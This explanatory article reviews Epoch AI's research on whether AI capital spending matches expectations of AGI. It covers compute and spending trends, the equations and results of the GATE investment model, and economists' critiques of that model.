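# Epoch AI on whether AI capital spending fits expectations of AGI

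## What does Epoch AI measure, and why would spending say anything about AGI?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power, cost and economics of artificial intelligence. It keeps public databases of AI models, chip sales and large data centers, runs benchmarks, and builds economic models of automation. It tracks the data centers using satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's 2025 impact report (2026) lists 21 full-time employees, $5 million in spending for the year, and $10.3 million raised from donors and collaborators. Epoch also does paid work for companies, including some whose spending it measures. Google DeepMind commissioned two of its 2025 studies, OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark, and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater bought consultations. Epoch publishes a list of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Unlike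 its reports, posts in its newsletter, Gradient Updates, such as Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), carry a notice that they give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

Much of Epoch's work bears on whether current spending on AI fits the expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Epoch's *AI in 2030*, a long forecast from September 2025 and one of the two studies for Google DeepMind, defines AGI somewhat more narrowly, as the ability to perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, which leaves out physical labor.

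Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, in this case mainly chips, servers and data centers. The hyperscalers are the largest builders of data centers, and Epoch's data cover five of them: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The usual measure of a single training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, and a run of 10^26 operations is very large. Epoch measures a stock of hardware by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new hardware.

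### From money to AGI and back

Epoch reasons that money buys compute, and that compute and better algorithms together produce capable AI systems. Those systems then automate work, which earns back the money and can pay for more compute. *AI in 2030* treats this as a loop in which growing investment lets compute keep growing, capabilities then improve fairly predictably, and the prospect of those capabilities is a reason to expect more investment.

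The loop holds only if every link does, and the later links are harder to measure. An August 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos. One in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. AI is therefore replacing other people's labor on some tasks for some workers, but the finding doesn't show how much anyone would pay for that.

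Researchers can study the link between AI spending and AGI in two ways. One is to assume that AI will eventually do all human work and ask how much the world should spend today to get there. Epoch's 2025 GATE model takes this approach, and its simulated economy puts more than a fifth of yearly output into AI. The other is to ask how fast companies' actual spending is growing, who pays for it, and whether it is on a path to AGI soon. The two approaches can give very different numbers without contradicting each other. If actual spending falls far short of the optimal level in GATE, investors may doubt that AGI is coming, or they may believe it is and face obstacles that the model leaves out.

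Actual spending can also be evidence in two ways. It causes progress by paying for the compute that makes better systems possible. It is also a sign of belief, because people who spend $38 billion on a building full of chips presumably expect something from it. Evidence against one reading may not affect the other.

### How much money, and how much compute

A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The largest data center in Epoch AI's summary of its findings as of mid-2026 is about this size. Amazon operates it for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or around $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

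*AI in 2030* extrapolates from such numbers. The compute used for the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. About five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 1,000, and the cluster for a run of that size would cost some $200 billion, a little under 1% of US GDP at the time of writing. Somebody must finance that investment in advance, but each model has to earn back only its own cost. That cost is much lower, in the billions, because a developer uses the same cluster for many models and spreads the purchase over the life of the chips. Confusing the two costs can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

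The projection also assumed that the installed stock of leading AI chips would grow only 2.3 times a year. Epoch thought training runs could grow faster than the stock because a frontier run then used only about 2.5% of it. But over five years, the stock would grow 64-fold while the largest run grew 1,000-fold. If runs last no longer than before, the largest one in 2030 would use nearly 40% of the world's AI chips while it lasted, when customers would also need chips to use existing models. So either the stock has to grow faster than Epoch assumed or the largest training runs have to grow more slowly.

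Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New capacity, a more current measure, has grown more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in October 2026, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total stock must eventually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips shows up in its accounts.

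Spending by the leading labs is growing faster than the world's supply of new chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, as Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year from a higher base, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

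Some of this growth comes from higher prices. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 (2026), in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, reported from Anthropic's filing that its $9.9 billion of third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at much higher prices than similar compute under multi-year contracts. A lab that needs compute quickly pays more per chip-hour, so its spending can rise faster than the amount of compute it gets. Adding the labs' spending to the hyperscalers' capex would also count some chips twice, because that capex already includes the chips hyperscalers rent to labs.

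Juniewicz estimated in June 2026 that US investment in computing infrastructure (data centers, hardware and networking) had reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. The boom accounts for only the increase, since companies were already buying plenty of servers.

These totals are an imprecise sign of belief in AGI, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab would add to that share, but Epoch AI still concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, also use their chips for cloud rentals and other AI applications. A hyperscaler could justify much of its capex by this kind of demand without holding any view on AGI.

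### Does compute still buy capability?

The argument that spending causes AI progress depends mostly on the link from compute to capability. *AI in 2030* defends this link by arguing that the most useful algorithms are those that let developers exploit more compute, so algorithms and compute advance together. It also lists the link as a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than forecast if compute is not the bottleneck.

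Anthropic provided a good deal of evidence for that possibility in December 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs pace their work by a measure of how well their models predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. The article adds that he still regards compute as perhaps the most important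 resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

Epoch's largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than a fifth of the compute of a model from the year before. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a related pattern in OpenAI's models, using figures from Kaplan. After pretraining, the first stage of training, GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137, because of reinforcement learning. That stage also uses compute, so the example shows only that a bigger pretraining run is a poor guide to which model is better, not that models can improve without compute.

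A training run of 10^26 operations is small relative to what AI developers spend on compute. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in typical training arithmetic. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the New Carlisle data center could complete such a run in about four days. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, which clearly covers much besides the final training runs of its models.

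Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov nonetheless cut his estimate for an earlier family of Claude models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in the thread, so that later stage of training doesn't explain why the figure is lower than outside estimates. Epoch's estimate that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 depends partly on such outside estimates, and an error of a factor of two or more in the recent ones would matter for the trend. The spending figures are more reliable, at least where they come from company filings.

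Effective compute can be written as E = C × A, where C is the compute in a training run and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Epoch's trend has C growing fivefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the other study for Google DeepMind, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that A grows about sixfold a year. At these rates, E grows 30-fold a year and takes about two years to increase a thousandfold. If spending stalled and C stopped growing, the same increase would take 3.9 years, which is not quite twice as long.

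This probably understates the damage, because A and C are not independent. Many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network on each input, might give a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from scale. Davidson, who also sits on Epoch's board, thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. It would presumably be larger over several years without growth in compute.

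Finding better algorithms also takes compute, and spending may be becoming more important to that work. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026 reports a trend in the same direction at OpenAI, where the value of the coding agents that researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. If AI systems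 do the research, a lab can spend money on more chips to run those systems and get better algorithms without waiting to hire people.

So the size of the largest training run can't be used to infer timelines from spending, though it once seemed that it could. A lab's total budget for research compute is a better measure, but outsiders mostly cannot separate it from the cost of serving customers. Spending is also weak evidence of whether AGI is near or far off. AGI could arrive despite modest spending because better algorithms can supply much of the progress, and it could remain distant despite rapid growth in spending because nobody knows how large E has to be. *AI in 2030* states that scaling trends cannot date AGI, since it is unclear how much more scaling AGI needs or whether it needs new ideas as well. It gives autonomously proving a substantive new theorem as an example of a task on which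 scaling had so far shown little progress. By August 2026, less than a year later, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in Epoch's count acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

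## How does GATE turn expected automation into a level of investment?

Epoch made a simpler case for enormous AI investment before it built GATE. In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues mainly asked whether power, chips, data and communication delays would let training runs keep growing fourfold a year. They concluded that runs of about 2×10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. They then asked why anyone would pay that much.

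Their answer starts from wages. They estimate that the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, while *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses about $50 trillion. If AI can do all of that work 20 years from now, getting there a year sooner gives the owners of the AI an extra year of revenue. At a discount rate of 5%, $50 trillion in 20 years is worth about $19 trillion today, so an investment of a few trillion dollars could pay off even if the owners captured only part of the money. Much of that revenue would just move from workers to owners, though, so society as a whole would gain only the extra output or leisure.

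An appendix to the 2024 report avoids this problem by counting consumption instead of wages. It supposes that people consume a constant amount c each year until full automation, the point at which AI can do all economically useful work, and that consumption then becomes infinite. A year of consuming c has a utility of −c^(−γ), where γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Infinite consumption has a utility of zero, the highest possible, so only the n years of waiting count:

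V = −c^(−γ) × (1 − β^(n+1)) / (1 − β)

Here β is the weight people give to next year relative to this one. Setting V equal for an early date n₁ and a late date n₂ shows how much consumption people would give up for the earlier date:

c₁/c₂ = [(1 − β^(n₁+1)) / (1 − β^(n₂+1))]^(1/γ)

With β = 0.98 and γ = 1, shortening the wait from 30 years to 20 gives a ratio of 0.74. People should therefore accept 26% less consumption in each year of the wait, or roughly $4.7 trillion a year in the United States.

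By the same formula, moving automation forward by one year, from year 30 to year 29, justifies giving up only 2.3% of consumption, or about $440 billion a year in the United States. The result also depends on the assumed preferences. With the 5% discount rate and gentler curvature (γ = 0.45) that Epoch later chose for GATE, the ten-year gain would be worth 34% of consumption.

Sevilla and colleagues called their assumptions aggressive. Their calculation also gives only the price people should be willing to pay for earlier automation. GATE adds an estimate of how much earlier the money would bring it.

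### Buying compute

Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) models the feedback loop between investment and automation with three linked modules: compute, automation and production. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximizes household welfare, makes all the choices.

The planner can spend money on chips, hardware research and software research. Let Q be the stock of physical compute in operations per year, H the yearly operations that a dollar of new chips provides, and S the efficiency of software. Effective compute is Q × S, up to a very distant ceiling set by the heat that computers give off. Better hardware raises H, which improves only the chips the planner buys afterwards, while better software raises S, which immediately makes every existing chip more useful.

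By default, H starts at 10^18 operations a year per dollar and improves by 27.5% a year, while S starts at 1 and improves by 70% a year. The software rate is far below the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025. Epoch chose a slow rate because it expected progress toward automating all tasks to lag behind progress on narrow benchmarks. Doubling research spending raises the rate of improvement by only about 10%, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one harder, more so for software than for hardware.

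Compute also wears out. Q shrinks by 30% a year, a rate that Epoch took mainly from chip failures in Titan, an American supercomputer. And the planner can't expand Q quickly without paying a premium. If i is the value of the new chips at ordinary prices, the planner has to spend

I = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + aiH/Q)^χ − 1]

where a is 2 years and χ is 4. For slow expansion, I is close to i. The premium then climbs steeply. Just replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and adding as much compute in a year as already exists costs 10 times.

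These adjustment costs represent real delays. A chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data center. But the formula makes fast growth more expensive than it has recently been. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have in Epoch AI's data, the planner would pay about 14 times the ordinary price. GATE's default for H implies an ordinary price of about $40,000 for an H100, not far below the cost at New Carlisle, which includes the building.

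Under the formula, when expansion is already very fast, spending rises with the fourth power of the number of chips, so ten times as much money buys only about 1.8 times as many chips. Much of a multitrillion-dollar investment total from the model can therefore be the extra cost of expanding quickly.

### Turning compute into digital workers

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training compute accumulates without depreciating, as if developers kept training a single model forever. Running a model for longer on a hard problem can partly make up for less training. With the default settings, 100,000 times as much compute at runtime can replace about 300 times as much training compute, and the planner can make this substitution wherever it is worthwhile.

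Epoch lines up all the tasks in the economy by difficulty. If C is training compute, including the boost from longer runtime, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/T₀) / log(T/T₀)

for C between T₀ and T. Below T₀ the share stays at its starting value f₀, which is 10%, and at T it reaches 100%. Epoch sets T at 10^36.5 effective operations. It took the number from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution. The paper allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41.

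The "FLOP gap" (FLOP is short for floating-point operation) is the number of factors of ten between T₀ and T. A wider gap makes automation more gradual. By default, the gap is 55% of the factors of ten between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (about 5×10^25 operations) and T, which comes to about 5.9 and puts T₀ near 10^30.6. Each tenfold increase in C beyond T₀ automates roughly another 15% of all tasks. Even with the full boost from runtime, the model from the start of 2025 falls short of T₀ by a factor of about 230, so additional training automates nothing new until the planner makes up that shortfall.

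Once AI can do a task, the planner can assign digital workers to it. The number of workers equals the runtime compute given to the task divided by the compute needed to match one human worker. That requirement ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest, and it is higher for tasks that AI can do only with extra runtime. Epoch estimates that the world had about 10^28 operations a year available for running AI at the start of 2025. If all of that went to one task at the minimum requirement, it would supply 20 billion digital workers for a task 30% of the way up the difficulty scale, but only 10,000 for the hardest task. The human labor force in GATE is 3.6 billion.

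### Bottlenecks between tasks

GATE's production function combines all this labor with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Leaving out land and natural resources, which have no weight in the default settings, output is

Y = A × [∫₀^f (L_i + N_i)^ρ di + ∫_f^1 L_i^ρ di]^((1−α)/ρ) × K^α

L_i and N_i are the human and digital workers on task i, K is capital, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. The capital share α is 0.35, and the substitution parameter ρ is −0.65. Because ρ is negative, tasks complement each other, so a great deal of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

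The following example of what this means for growth uses the paper's defaults but isn't in the paper. An economy without AI has its workers spread evenly over all tasks, and its capital is held fixed. It then gets unlimited AI labor on a share f of tasks. Since ρ is negative, infinite labor raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the brackets. If the displaced workers stay idle, the value in the brackets falls to (1 − f) times its old level. The exponent outside the brackets is 0.65/−0.65, or −1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

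If the displaced workers instead move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people as before, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)^1.65.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.19 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.80 times |
| 50% | 2.00 times | 3.14 times |
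| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

An economy that went from no automation to 30% in three years would grow by about 22% a year if workers moved and 13% if they stayed idle. But GATE starts at 10% automation, and going from 10% to 30% multiplies output by only 1.51 even when workers move, which is 15% a year over three years. Capital also grows in the full model, which raises growth further. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year at 30% automation.

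The gains are finite, despite the infinite supply of AI labor, because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect. Its strength depends on ρ, for which the paper allows values from −5 to −0.2. With 30% of tasks automated and workers moving freely, output rises 1.3-fold when ρ is −5 and fourfold when it is −0.2. Epoch's default comes from economy-wide estimates of substitution, and the paper acknowledges that there is very little evidence on substitution between tasks.

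Whether displaced workers can move to other tasks matters most when bottlenecks are severe. If tasks were perfect complements, so that output depended entirely on the scarcest one, automating 30% of them would raise output by 26% if the displaced workers moved, because more people would be available for the scarce tasks, but not at all if they stayed idle. GATE offers only these two extremes, with free movement as the default. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the middle ground, where displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations.

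### Why the planner invests early

Each year the planner divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The aim is to maximize

∫ e^(−(r−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, r is a discount rate of 5%, g is population growth of 0.25% and η is 1.45. The parameter η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. No formula gives the solution directly, so a computer starts from a guess for every year's decisions and improves it step by step. It plans over about 160 years and reports the first 80.

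Full automation is the reward the planner is working toward. Human labor is scarce and grows slowly, but once AI can do every task, the economy can in effect build more workers. Doubling both AI labor and capital then doubles output, so population growth no longer limits economic growth.

As in the 2024 calculation, utility has a ceiling because η is above 1, which makes it very valuable to reach automation sooner. A year at ten times today's consumption, ten years from now, makes up for cutting consumption by 20% for about four years today. But people who expect to be much richer later also have good reason to consume more now, and a higher η strengthens that reason. At the default η, the planner still sacrifices a lot of current consumption.

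Much of the spending has to come before AI brings in comparable revenue, because automation stays at 10% until training compute reaches T₀. Waiting for revenue would only delay when revenue starts to grow. The planner also doesn't lose early investments when the chips wear out, because the training done on them lasts, as do improvements in hardware and software. Adjustment costs depend on how fast the stock grows relative to its size, so a larger stock this year also makes next year's purchases cheaper. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) describes the result as a large shift of resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centers while AI still adds little to output.

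Epoch AI explains in the documentation that GATE's optimizer looks for the best allocation from the first simulated year, so investment can start far from the real figure and doesn't have to build up from it.

### What Epoch assumes

GATE's most important assumption, built into its automation function, is that enough effective compute would automate 100% of tasks. The model can estimate when full automation would be worth buying, but it can't provide evidence that compute would achieve it. Economists disagree about whether it would. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Anton Korinek treats task difficulty as a continuous scale that AI will gradually climb, while Daron Acemoglu expects AI to remain limited to easy tasks for the foreseeable future.

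By default, the planner has no such doubts and knows in advance how much compute each task requires. An optional setting instead gives the planner several possible automation curves, which are identical up to a point and then level off at different heights. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance to a limit of half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of 80%, and 20% to full automation. When AI passes the halfway mark, the planner rules out the first limit and, following the paper's rule, raises the other two chances to 60% and 40%. The uncertainty makes early investment riskier and so reduces it. But Epoch keeps full automation as the true outcome, so the pessimistic curves always turn out to be wrong.

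Epoch also assumes that software can do physical work. A digital worker in GATE replaces a human on any task, from accounting to plumbing, so the planner never has to buy a robot. The planner also never runs short of training data. Other omissions have the opposite effect. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, even when AI could do the research, and AI never takes on tasks that people don't already do.

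Finally, GATE has no competing firms. The planner counts every benefit of an investment, whoever receives it, whereas a company counts only what it can earn. GATE also has no wages, prices or interest rates, so AI investment can't become harder to finance as it grows. To approximate the behavior of firms, users can turn on a "research wedge", which makes the planner act as if only a fraction of its research spending (one-eighth at the suggested setting) had any effect. But research spending has such steeply diminishing returns in GATE that dividing it by eight lowers the expected rate of improvement by only about a quarter, and the wedge doesn't change the planner's expected return on buying chips.

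## How much investment does GATE justify, and why is actual spending so much lower?

With GATE's default settings, a fifth or more of the world's output goes into AI from the first year. In its March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, Epoch put the figure at 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called it unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put it at $25 trillion for 2025 and, in a note, at 24% of gross world product. They compared this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for Stargate, a plan to build data centers in the United States. The partners meant to spread that money over four years, so the annual gap is even wider.

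Investing 24% of output in AI would use up most of the world's savings, about 27% of output according to the World Bank figure that Epoch AI used to set up the model. Replacing ordinary capital as it wears out already costs about as much as the world saves. Under GATE's defaults, 6.5% of a $450 trillion stock wears out each year, or $29 trillion. To invest so much in AI, the planner has to let buildings and machines run down, cut consumption, or both.

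### What the figure includes

AI investment in *GATE* differs somewhat from the hyperscalers' capex. It includes spending on chips, chip factories and data centers, as well as on hardware and software research. Capex leaves out most research salaries but includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

These differences are far too small to explain the gap. Epoch assumed that at the start of the simulation the world was spending $200 billion a year on compute (extrapolated from what large AI firms spent in 2024), $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. GATE's $25 trillion is about 80 times the total. Even at the top of Epoch's ranges, the three starting figures would add up to $1.8 trillion, and GATE's figure would still be 14 times as high.

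The gap looks much smaller in chips than in dollars, because expanding quickly carries a steep premium in GATE. The planner starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI, which would cost only $10 billion at GATE's ordinary price. Under the adjustment-cost formula, if it spends $200 billion in a year from that starting point, it gets new chips worth about $13 billion at the ordinary price. If it spends $11 trillion, or 10% of world output, it gets chips worth about $43 billion. So 55 times as much money buys only 3.4 times as many chips. Epoch had little evidence for how steep the premium should be, and the total in dollars depends heavily on it.

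### Weakening the assumptions

Potlogea and Ho tested whether less favorable assumptions would reduce the investment. They first turned on the research wedge at a setting of 10, but investment in 2025 barely changed. They concluded that uncaptured benefits don't fully explain the gap.

That test covers only part of the problem, because the wedge applies to research spending but not to training. The *GATE* paper itself likens training to research, since a trained model can be copied any number of times without more training. A developer that pays for a training run may also lose much of the benefit to rivals, who can imitate its methods or train on its model's outputs.

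Adding uncertainty lowered investment more. Potlogea and Ho kept the wedge and had the planner assume a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would reach 100%. Initial investment fell from 24% of gross world product to around 15%, or about $16 trillion.

A 50% chance of full automation is still optimistic, and they don't report a run with a much lower chance. As a very rough guide, suppose that each further halving of the chance cut investment by the same proportion as the first. A 5% chance of full automation would then justify investing about 3% of gross world product, or $3.5 trillion a year, and a 1% chance would justify a little over $1 trillion. In reality, investment could fall faster than this as the chance drops. Doubt about full automation can therefore explain much of the gap, but on this extrapolation the doubt would have to be extreme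 to explain all of it.

GATE's growth results are as extraordinary as its investment results. The announcement of *GATE* reports that while AI is automating the economy, growth is 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely". Explosive growth, above 30% a year, starts when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

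Potlogea and Ho also ran GATE with the wedge, the uncertainty and a ban on workers changing tasks together. Growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the 20th century. It still became explosive around full automation. They concluded that bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had expected, and that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen this century or that it won't. They were reluctant to keep adding bottlenecks until the results looked plausible, because that would force the model to give the answer they wanted.

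It is hard to reject the growth figure and keep the investment figure, though, because the prospect of that growth makes the planner invest so much. If 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely however much anyone spends, something GATE leaves out must delay the payoff, and a later payoff justifies less spending now. At a 5% discount rate, a ten-year delay makes a given sum worth 39% less today.

### Does the gap show underinvestment?

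Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the gap. Besides uncertainty and benefits that investors don't capture, they suggest that investors may expect regulation to block the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. Automating physical work may cost more than GATE assumes, because it requires robots. Psychology may also play a part, since people tend to avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate, expect the world to go on as before, and follow the crowd. Finally, GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see.

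They still conclude that the results are at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that AI's harms have to count against this. They write that if something close to GATE is right, current investment is too cautious rather than a bubble.

Only some of the proposed explanations for the gap suggest that the world is investing too little. If investors are following the crowd, or can't capture the benefits of their spending, it probably is. If the obstacle is the cost of robots, GATE's figure is too high and investors may be right. If the obstacle is regulation or taxes, investors are right to hold back, but society might still gain if they spent more.

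The gap doesn't show which explanation is correct. Investors who don't share the planner's certainty about full automation would spend far less, and if they are right about the odds, they aren't making a mistake. The model could also be wrong, which is usually the first thing to suspect when a model's output is 80 times the observed figure. The gap is evidence of underinvestment only if there are separate reasons to trust GATE more than investors.

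Potlogea and Ho offer two such reasons. One is that they took a standard growth model, added the engineering of AI, set the parameters from the best available evidence, and found that rapid growth survived most of the objections they tested. This has some force as an argument about growth. But Epoch AI says the parameters that matter most include the compute needed for full automation and the range of compute over which automation happens. It describes the first as highly uncertain and the evidence for the second as weak.

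The other, less persuasive reason is that some critics say GATE exaggerates AI's effects and others say it understates them. Errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, and an omission that makes the model's growth too slow doesn't necessarily make its investment too low.

GATE is useful for checking whether someone's views on AI and investment are consistent. Someone who is confident that enough compute will lead to full automation within a few decades, and who expects few delays in deploying it, should think that investing trillions of dollars a year is worthwhile. Anyone who considers that much spending absurd should work out which of GATE's assumptions they reject.

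### Markets, harms and slow adoption

Epoch AI has published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who called GATE "an impressive achievement" and recommended publishing the paper. His main criticism was that GATE uses a single constant, ρ, to set how strongly human and AI labor depend on each other. But this dependence is likely to change as AI improves. An AI system that does routine work makes experienced people more valuable, but a later system might supervise or replace them. Golub thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed between parts of the economy.

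Potlogea and Ho can reply that the model usually still produces a large acceleration even with much stricter bottlenecks. But the stricter values of ρ they tested stay constant, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

Golub also discussed the lack of markets in GATE. With competitive and sufficiently complete markets, firms would make the same choices as the planner, apart from research spillovers. But real AI markets may be close to winner-take-all, in which case firms might overinvest early on to improve their chances of winning a monopoly. That would push actual spending above the planner's level, making the gap harder to explain.

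He raised another problem with the case for underinvestment. Firms that develop AI ignore some of its harms as well as some of its benefits, so it isn't obvious that there is too little AI research. The harms he listed were dangerous weapons and biological hazards getting out of control, and political instability. Harms that firms ignore can't explain why they spend so little, but they do reduce the amount that society should want them to spend. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu and Lensman showed in 2024 that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and firms don't bear all of them.

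*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives an example of such a harm. In its model, a firm that automates saves on wages, but its laid-off workers spend less, which costs the N firms in the market a total of ℓ in revenue. The firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of this. With ten firms, it ignores the 90% of the loss that falls on the others, so it automates more than would be best for the ten together. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where k is the rate at which the cost of adjustment rises with automation, as long as the actual and ideal levels of automation are both strictly between zero and 100%. GATE can't produce this effect, because one representative household receives all of the economy's output and has no wages to lose. But the example concerns how much firms use AI and doesn't show that they invest too much in developing it.

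The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were more skeptical of GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell reasoned that perhaps a quarter of jobs can be done remotely. Even if AI could suddenly do all non-physical work, companies would have to automate practically all of those jobs by 2027 to get such growth. There would be too little time to build robots for the rest, or for the extra output to pay for much new capital.

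Their objection about the absence of robots applies well beyond 2027. GATE treats all ordinary capital as interchangeable, but full automation would mean replacing much of the world's equipment with machines that AI can operate. Fradkin compared this to electric cars, which are still only part of the fleet after years of production. He also noted that companies tend to reorganize their work for years before a new technology raises measured output. GATE includes neither delay, though both would reduce the return on buying chips early.

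Benzell and Fradkin also tried the online version of the model and couldn't find settings that avoided a takeoff. Even with the most pessimistic values Benzell could enter, the world economy was growing by 10% a year by 2030. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the boom moved from 2027 to 2028, and he pointed out that nobody really knows what that range should be. Users can limit automation to, say, 80% of tasks, but Epoch AI reports that if the limit is high enough, the results up to that point are usually similar to those with full automation.

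Benzell also criticizes GATE for having a single household decide how much the world saves, which directly affects the investment figure. Automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, and governments can also change national saving by running deficits. Benzell would rather let users choose the saving rate. That would make GATE more flexible for building scenarios, but it would no longer estimate how much investment is worthwhile.

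He also objected that GATE has one continuous training run, while in reality several labs train similar models in parallel. He suggested dividing the training compute by five, and thought the resulting delay might be only about a year. Where more compute automates more tasks, a fivefold cut lowers the automated share by about 11 percentage points under GATE's default settings. This duplication makes each dollar of training less useful, even if the race between labs raises total spending. Fradkin guessed that uncaptured benefits outweigh the effects of the race, which would leave AI investment too low overall.

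Both economists still valued GATE for making technologists' assumptions clear enough for economists to dispute, though neither thought it was useful for prediction. Epoch describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's own forecasts.

### Is GATE too conservative?

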